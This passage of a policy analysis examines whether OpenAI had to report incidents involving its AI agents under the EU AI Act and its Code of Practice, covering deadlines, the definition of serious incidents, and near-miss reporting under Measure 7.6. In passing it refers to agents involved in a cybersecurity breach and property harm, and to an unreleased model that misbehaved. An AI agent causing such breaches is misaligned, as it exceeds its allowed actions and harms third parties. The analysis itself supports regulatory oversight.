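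The deadline is also uncertain. The researchers published their account on 11 September 2026. If OpenAI first learned of its agents' involvement that day, it had until 16 September to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the only harm was to property, it had until 26 September, eight days after Euractiv published its story. If OpenAI had known since May, it missed the deadline by months in either case.

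Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incidents" fairly narrowly, since it reported only what appears to be the most serious of these cases. That is plausible, and the narrow interpretation fits the Act's wording better than the Commission's interpretation does. If the Commission fined OpenAI for not reporting the wiki, it would probably have to persuade the Court that the list of harms in Article 3(49) covers more than its wording suggests.

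All three incidents happened before the Commission could fine model providers. That might protect OpenAI from a fine for its security in May or July, but would offer less protection against a fine for a report that is still missing.

### Near misses and similar models

The wiki and RubyGems incidents may both count as near misses. Signatories do not have to report near misses separately, but under Measure 7.6 they must update a model's safety report if a near miss undermines the case for the model's safety. This duty could also bring such cases to the AI Office.

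This measure covers near misses "involving the model or a similar model". If an unreleased OpenAI model misbehaved in May and OpenAI was already selling a model with similar abilities and tendencies, OpenAI may have had to reassess the one on sale. It could not avoid this by arguing that the Act exempts testing, because the reassessment concerns a released model. It also would not matter that the wiki incident did not meet the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). OpenAI would then have to give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally.

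In comments to Tech Policy Press, Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, proposed a similar approach, examining whether companies keep their commitments under the Code. He also wanted regulators to clarify what safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the problem.

The Commission could use Measure 7.6 without winning either legal dispute, but only against signatories of the Code. It would have to show that the incident materially undermined the developer's case that a released model is safe, and the developer could reply that the released version has safeguards that the test version lacked. If a company has not signed the Code, the Commission would have to rely directly on the duty in Article 55 to assess systemic risks. It could still argue that a developer who ignores what a model did in testing has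 not properly assessed a similar model that it sells.
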